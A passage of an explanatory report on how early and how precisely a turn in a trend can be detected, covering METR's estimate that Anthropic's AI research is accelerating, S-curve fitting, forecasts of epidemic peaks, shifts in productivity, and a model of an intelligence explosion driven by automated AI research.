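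Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these three measures best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate. It found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their training on that kind of task.

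A second speed-up may have begun in late 2025. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports how the estimate varies.

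| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true pace was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. That range makes a large difference to the time remaining. A level of ability four years away at the old pace would be about three years away at 1.3 times that pace, two years at 1.9 times, and 16 months at 3 times.

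Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help rival developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The cause of the acceleration matters because better models could speed up progress further if AI is doing more of the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR also thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

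The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and then continued at a roughly steady pace. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. So each company's pace has doubled once, and the leading edge of the field isn't improving four times as fast as before. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning a year later. If part of its gain was catching up, we would expect the smaller figure for all developers, though METR offers other explanations for the gap.

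A one-off improvement might also account for part of the bend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits well.

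The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that AI caused most of it is much weaker. A further rise in the pace would favour METR's explanation, while a steady pace from here would favour nostalgebraist's. There is only about a year of data since the bend, which is too little to distinguish the two.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimate to forecast a date in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their new date relies on the size of the speed-up and METR's guess about its cause, both of which are uncertain, and they couldn't have forecast it from the date of the bend alone.

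### How far the result extends beyond software

These measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That makes it easy to train AI by rewarding success, so progress may be faster there than elsewhere. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that METR staff didn't find any of the evaluations designed by AI useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It also reports that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

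Horizons are also much shorter on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is growing, at least at OpenAI. This suggests that ability on real work is improving more slowly than the chart implies, whereas a constant gap would only delay the trend.

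METR has found similar exponential trends in some other fields, but the time a task takes people isn't always a useful measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that it barely predicted AI's success at understanding video, and that another team found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For such tasks, a bend in the time horizon would be weak evidence of whether AI was getting better.

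A bend in AI ability is therefore not the same as a bend in technology as a whole. Faster programming can speed up AI research because much of that research is programming. But a new drug still needs clinical trials, and a new power station still has to be built. National productivity figures don't yet show a clear upturn.

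## How early and how precisely can an inflection be detected?

AI capabilities seem to have started improving faster about a year ago, and analysts still disagree about how much faster and why. Such a turn is easiest to date once it is in the past, because there is data from both sides of it. It is much harder to recognise as it happens, when there is plenty of data from before it but very little from after, and much harder again to forecast, when there is no data from after it.

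### Why noise hides the bend

To find an inflection point, one has to estimate the curve's second derivative, the change in its yearly gain. With yearly data, this means taking differences twice, which comes to

next level − 2 × this level + last level.

If each level has an independent standard error of s, the second difference has a standard error of √(1 + 4 + 1) × s, or about 2.4s. The second difference itself is tiny. For example, a logistic curve might rise from 10% of its ceiling in year 0 to 90% in year 200, and someone might measure its level every year with a standard error of 1% of the ceiling.

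| Quantity (as % of the ceiling) | Largest true value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 1 |
| Yearly gain | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| Yearly change in the gain | 0.0046 | 2.4 |

The error in the last row is about 500 times as large as the bend. Comparing levels further apart helps, because the effect of the bend grows with the square of the gap while the error stays the same. But the effect only equals the error when the gap reaches about 23 years, which requires 46 years of data. Even that holds only where the curve bends most, about 60 years before and after the inflection, and at the inflection itself there is no bend to measure. Practical methods therefore use the shape of the whole record.

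### Dating a turn without choosing a curve

In *Developing methods for identifying the inflection point of a convex/concave curve*, Christopoulos (2014) proposed two methods that don't assume a particular formula for the curve.

1. Draw a straight line from the first data point to the last.
2. Find the point furthest below the line and the point furthest above it. The low point should come first.
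3. Take the date halfway between them as the estimate.
4. Keep only the data between those two points, and repeat until the estimate settles or too few points remain.

For an upward turn the high point comes first, and the rest is the same.

Technology A, the imaginary example with a downward turn, had levels of 10, 11, 13, 17, 23, 27, 29 and 30 in years 0 to 7. It is furthest below the line in year 2 and furthest above it in year 5. The estimated inflection is the midpoint, 3.5, which is the middle of the year in which A gained most. The method is fairly sensitive, though. If someone had measured 30 instead of 29 in year 6, the furthest point above the line would move to year 6 and the estimate to 4.0.

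The example also shows that the method detects a turn late. A's growth has already slowed in year 5, but all the earlier points after year 0 lie below a line drawn from year 0 to year 5, so the method finds no turn. Points first appear above the line when the data reach year 6. This delay occurs even though A's levels contain no error.

Christopoulos's second method compares areas, rather than distances, between the curve and a line. When a record has no inflection, the method still gives a date near one edge of the data. If growth only speeds up, as on an exponential curve, that edge is the most recent date. Someone who didn't check for this would conclude that the inflection was happening now.

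Both methods do well when the record covers the whole curve. Christopoulos tested them on a symmetrical S-curve with its inflection at 5.0, using 501 points with errors of up to 0.5% of the ceiling, and got estimates of 5.00 and 5.01. When the data began shortly before the inflection, the area method gave 4.77 at first and 5.04 after repetition. On a Gompertz curve, repetition reduced the distance method's estimate from 5.22 to 5.06. Historical records of technology are rarely this good. They often have a few dozen points with errors of several percent, and the errors in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, which the tests didn't include.

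### Fitting an S-curve to part of the data

A forecaster who is willing to assume a logistic curve can estimate the turn before the record covers the far side of it. Modis, who compiled the milestones, has fitted well over 15,000 such curves. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, recommends choosing the curve that minimises

χ² = sum of [(observed level − level on the curve) / error]².

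To fit an S-curve, a computer starts with guesses for the ceiling, the steepness and the date of the inflection. It divides the gap between each measurement and the curve by the measurement's error, squares the results and adds them up, then adjusts the three numbers until the sum stops falling. Dividing by the error gives precise measurements more weight. The forecaster can then check how far each number can change before the fit becomes clearly worse, which gives a range for the date.

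The weak point is the size of the error, which forecasters usually have to guess. When Modis updated a curve of AIDS victims in the United States ten years later, he found that the old figures had changed by up to 80%. Even a perfect count can be far from the trend. The number of Nobel prizes Americans won each year is known exactly, but no prizes were awarded during part of the Second World War, so those years fall far from any smooth curve.

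Fitted logistic curves also tend to level off too early and too low. Modis corrects for this by making several fits with different weights and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. An S-curve fitted to a trend that is still accelerating will probably have the same bias and place the inflection point too early.

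In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Modis fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data to find out how large the errors usually are. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to 10%, the error in the ceiling will be under 20% with 90% confidence. Modis later gave the confidence as 95%.

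A 20% error in the ceiling greatly changes the estimate of the time remaining. Suppose an observer is at the inflection point of the 200-year curve, in year 100, and knows the current level and pace of progress exactly.

| Fitted ceiling | Where the fit puts the turn | Years until 90% of the fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 17 years ago | 58 |
| Correct | Now | 100 |
| 20% too high | 18 years from now | 135 |

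So an observer with data on half the curve can't tell whether the inflection has happened, and the longest estimate of the time remaining is more than twice the shortest. The simulation is the favourable case because its data came from logistic curves. With real data, the shape of the curve is uncertain too, as with the four shapes that fit METR's results equally well.

A close fit to past data does little to ensure a reliable projection. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* describes logistic fits to French COVID-19 cases from 4 to 20 March 2020. Every fit explained more than 99% of the variation in the data. Yet the projections depended heavily on the last few days, and dropping days from the end of the record changed them much more than dropping days from the start.

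### Why an epidemic's peak is hard to forecast

Epidemics are a good test of forecasting methods because they produce daily data and the outcome is known within months. The turning point of interest is usually the peak in active cases. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues modeled the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. People in their model can be infected, recover or die, and move in and out of confinement.

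In this model, a lockdown always bends the curve of infections downward, and the early part of the bend looks much the same whether cases will later fall or keep growing. If enough people stay confined, each infected person infects fewer than one other, and cases peak and fall. If too many people leave confinement, cases keep growing exponentially at a slower rate. With the middle values from the Spanish fit, growth slows from about 50% a day to about 2% a day, and confinement alone never makes it negative.

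Castro and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 29 March 2020. The model fitted well but gave only a 26% chance that Spain's lockdown would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Events with a 26% chance happen often, and the forecast assumed that policy would stay the same, but Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March. A forecaster looking only at case counts could not have known that policy would change.

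Better data would not have removed the problem. The team used the model to generate artificial data with no errors or gaps, then fitted the model to the data from the growth phase. A wide range of futures still fitted those data, because exponential growth magnifies tiny differences in the estimated rates. Adding days of data didn't always narrow the range. Even with data from three weeks after the peak, the date when Spain would fall below 1,000 confirmed cases was uncertain by about three months.

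Technology rarely grows as fast as an epidemic, so errors in its estimated growth rate take longer to build up. But as with an epidemic, the same early slowdown can lead to two different futures. If chip performance starts to improve more slowly, for example, it might eventually reach a ceiling or just continue to grow exponentially at a lower rate.

Scott Alexander's advice to look for the cause of a slowdown also applies to epidemics. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, on the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, reports that simple models struggled to forecast the turning point from case counts. Estimates of the epidemic's total size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers fall to a low level from May each year, which suggested a turning point before May 2016 regardless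 of the shape of the case curve.

### How long recognition takes

Recognising a turn that has just happened is easier than predicting one. During the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, cases levelled off, rose again and then levelled off for good. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* refitted a growth curve as each batch of data came in, and found that an observer could have detected the three turns 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred. The second turn, when cases began to rise again, was detectable because the curve for the first wave no longer gave a stable date for the first turn.

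The last turn came on 24 May, about 26 days into the second wave. The fit put it on day 24.6 with data up to 25 May, and on day 27.4 with data up to 29 May. From 31 May onward, every estimate was within a tenth of a day of 26.4. The estimate therefore settled a week after the turn, a delay of about a quarter of the time from the start of the wave to its turn. If a rise took a century to reach its turn, the same proportional delay would be more than 25 years, roughly the time it took world population to fall visibly below the formula behind von Foerster's failed date.

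US productivity is a closer parallel to technology, and its record is much noisier. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Kahn and Rich estimate that productivity growth slowed by about 1.5 percentage points in 1973 and rose by about the same amount in the mid-1990s. But annualized quarterly growth has a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, and in 43% of quarters it was above 5% or below zero.

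With this much noise, the average of n quarters has a standard error of 4/√n points if the quarters are independent. A change of 1.5 points is twice that error when n is about 28, so an economist would need roughly seven years of data after the change. The real wait is longer because the effects of recessions and recoveries last for several quarters.

Economists took many years to recognise the slowdown of 1973. According to Kahn and Rich, many people believe that this delay led policymakers to overestimate how fast the economy could grow and to keep interest rates too low, which contributed to the double-digit inflation that followed. In the late 1990s, economists disagreed about whether faster growth was a lasting change or just the effect of a boom. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, found that a simple updating rule describes how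 economists revised their long-run forecasts in both periods. Under such a rule, forecasters move their estimate part of the way towards each new figure. A forecaster who closed a tenth of the gap each year, for example, would take more than six years to recognise half of a change.

Formal tests were little help. Van Norden noted in *Are We There Yet?* that they were rare, and researchers had hardly studied how large or long-lasting a change had to be for a test to detect it.

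Kahn and Rich tried to shorten the delay by looking for a shift common to productivity, consumption and wages, which economic theory predicts will follow the same long-run trend. Their model assumes that the economy is always in either a fast-growth or a slow-growth state and calculates the probability of each. They ran it on the figures available in each year. By 1998 the probability of fast growth had risen noticeably, and by 1999 it was almost as high as it looked in hindsight. The model would therefore have detected the change within two years. *Tracking the new economy*, an earlier paper that used the same approach, found that productivity data alone did not provide enough evidence of a change.

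This success is less impressive because Kahn and Rich designed the model after the speed-up was already well known. The model did badly in its next real test. In mid-2005 it began to signal a return to slow growth, but the signal faded after statisticians revised the wage figures upward, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich concluded that the trend was still strong. Productivity growth had in fact slowed around the middle of the decade, so the original signal was more accurate than their later conclusion.

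The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016) notes how quickly opinion moved between optimism and pessimism, and sensibly concludes that trend growth changes often, is hard to identify in real time, or both.

### An intelligence explosion with random timing

Suppose instead that progress is heading for an explosion and an observer has perfect records of it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how soon the observer could tell, in a model where AI systems do the research that improves AI.

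Improvements arrive one at a time, at random, at an average rate proportional to A^ε, where A is ability. Each one multiplies A by 1 + h. When ε is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential on average. When ε is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and ε corresponds to B.

Li and colleagues illustrate the model with ε = 0.39, a central estimate from a working paper by Chan and colleagues on automated AI research. If every improvement doubles ability, each one multiplies the arrival rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. The expected waits are then 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, for a total of 19 months. Because the waits are random, the time to the explosion varies, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 9.7 to 31.9 months.

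**Detecting the acceleration.** The observer records the waits between improvements and has to decide whether the rate is constant or rising. Write ℓ for ε × ln(1 + h), the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the rate. After k improvements, the logarithm of the rate has risen by kℓ, and the evidence in the next wait is roughly proportional to (kℓ)². Adding this up over n improvements gives about ℓ²n³/3. The evidence therefore grows with the cube of n, and the number of improvements needed follows a cube-root law:

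n ≈ (12z²/ℓ²)^(1/3).

Here z depends on the chance of error the observer will accept, and is 1.645 for 5%. In the example, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.693 = 0.270, so n is about 7.6, or eight improvements in practice. The expected time left is then e^(−ℓn) ≈ 0.127 of the original, or about an eighth.

The formula is accurate only when each improvement speeds up progress slightly, and a 31% speedup is too large for it. Li and colleagues also calculated the exact numbers. After eight improvements the chance of error is still 6.4%, so the observer needs nine, and by then only 8.8% of the expected time is left. The table gives the exact results for improvements of different sizes, with times in months.

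| Each improvement | Number needed | Expected time until the decision | Expected time left | 5th to 95th percentile of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4–10.8 |
| Adds 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4–6.9 |
| Doubles ability | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9–2.8 |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |

Early warning is therefore possible when progress consists of many small steps, because the observer collects data quickly. If progress comes in a few large jumps, most of the time has passed before the pattern is clear. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, and it isn't obvious what should count as one improvement. For example, OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical work contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and the company withdrew three of them a day later.

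**Estimating the time left.** As the date approaches, the uncertainty in the forecast shrinks in absolute terms but stays the same as a share of the time remaining. In the doubling example, the standard deviation is 37% of the expected time remaining at every stage. The forecast is 19 months, give or take 7, at the start, and 1.7 months, give or take 0.6, after nine improvements. The share stays constant because the process after any improvement is a faster copy of the whole process, with all the waits shortened by the same factor.

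This limits how long anyone can safely put off preparing. Li and colleagues calculate that for a 12-month response to have a 95% chance of being ready in time, it has to begin while the expected wait for the next improvement is at least 5.6 months. In their example the first wait is 4.5 months, so it is already too late for that when the process begins.

**When the feedback may be barely strong enough.** Both results so far assume that the observer knows ε. If ε could be any value above zero, however small, the expected wait is infinite. With growth starting at the same pace, the smooth version of the model gives an explosion after 1.4 years if ε is 0.39, 14 years if it is 0.039, and 139 years if it is 0.0039. Suppose all small values are about equally likely. The band from 0.0039 to 0.039 is then a tenth as likely as the band from 0.039 to 0.39, but its waits are ten times as long, so both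 bands add the same amount to the average. Each of the infinitely many smaller bands adds that amount again.

The median is a better summary here. With a range of exponents based on one published estimate, Li and colleagues find a 74% chance that the feedback is strong enough for an explosion. If it is, the median wait in the smooth version is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten.

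Any fixed delay in putting each improvement to use, however short, removes the explosion. Ord found much the same for a minimum time between rounds of improvement. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of ability eventually doubles about every six months.

The detection results assume close to the best case for the observer, who sees every improvement and its exact date, and knows both the original rate and how much each improvement would speed things up if progress were accelerating. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that not knowing the original rate would raise the number of improvements needed by about 59%. If the observer doesn't know the size of the speed-up either, and it could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements is enough. However, real observers can also use evidence that the model leaves out, such as how much of the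 research AI systems are doing.

The test also assumes that any acceleration began with the first observation. Someone looking for an upward turn doesn't know whether or when the acceleration began, and has to estimate that date from the same few waits. Li and colleagues leave this problem open. They also warn that their error rates don't apply to an observer who repeats the test after every improvement. Anyone watching for a turn would do this, and each new test adds another chance of a false alarm.
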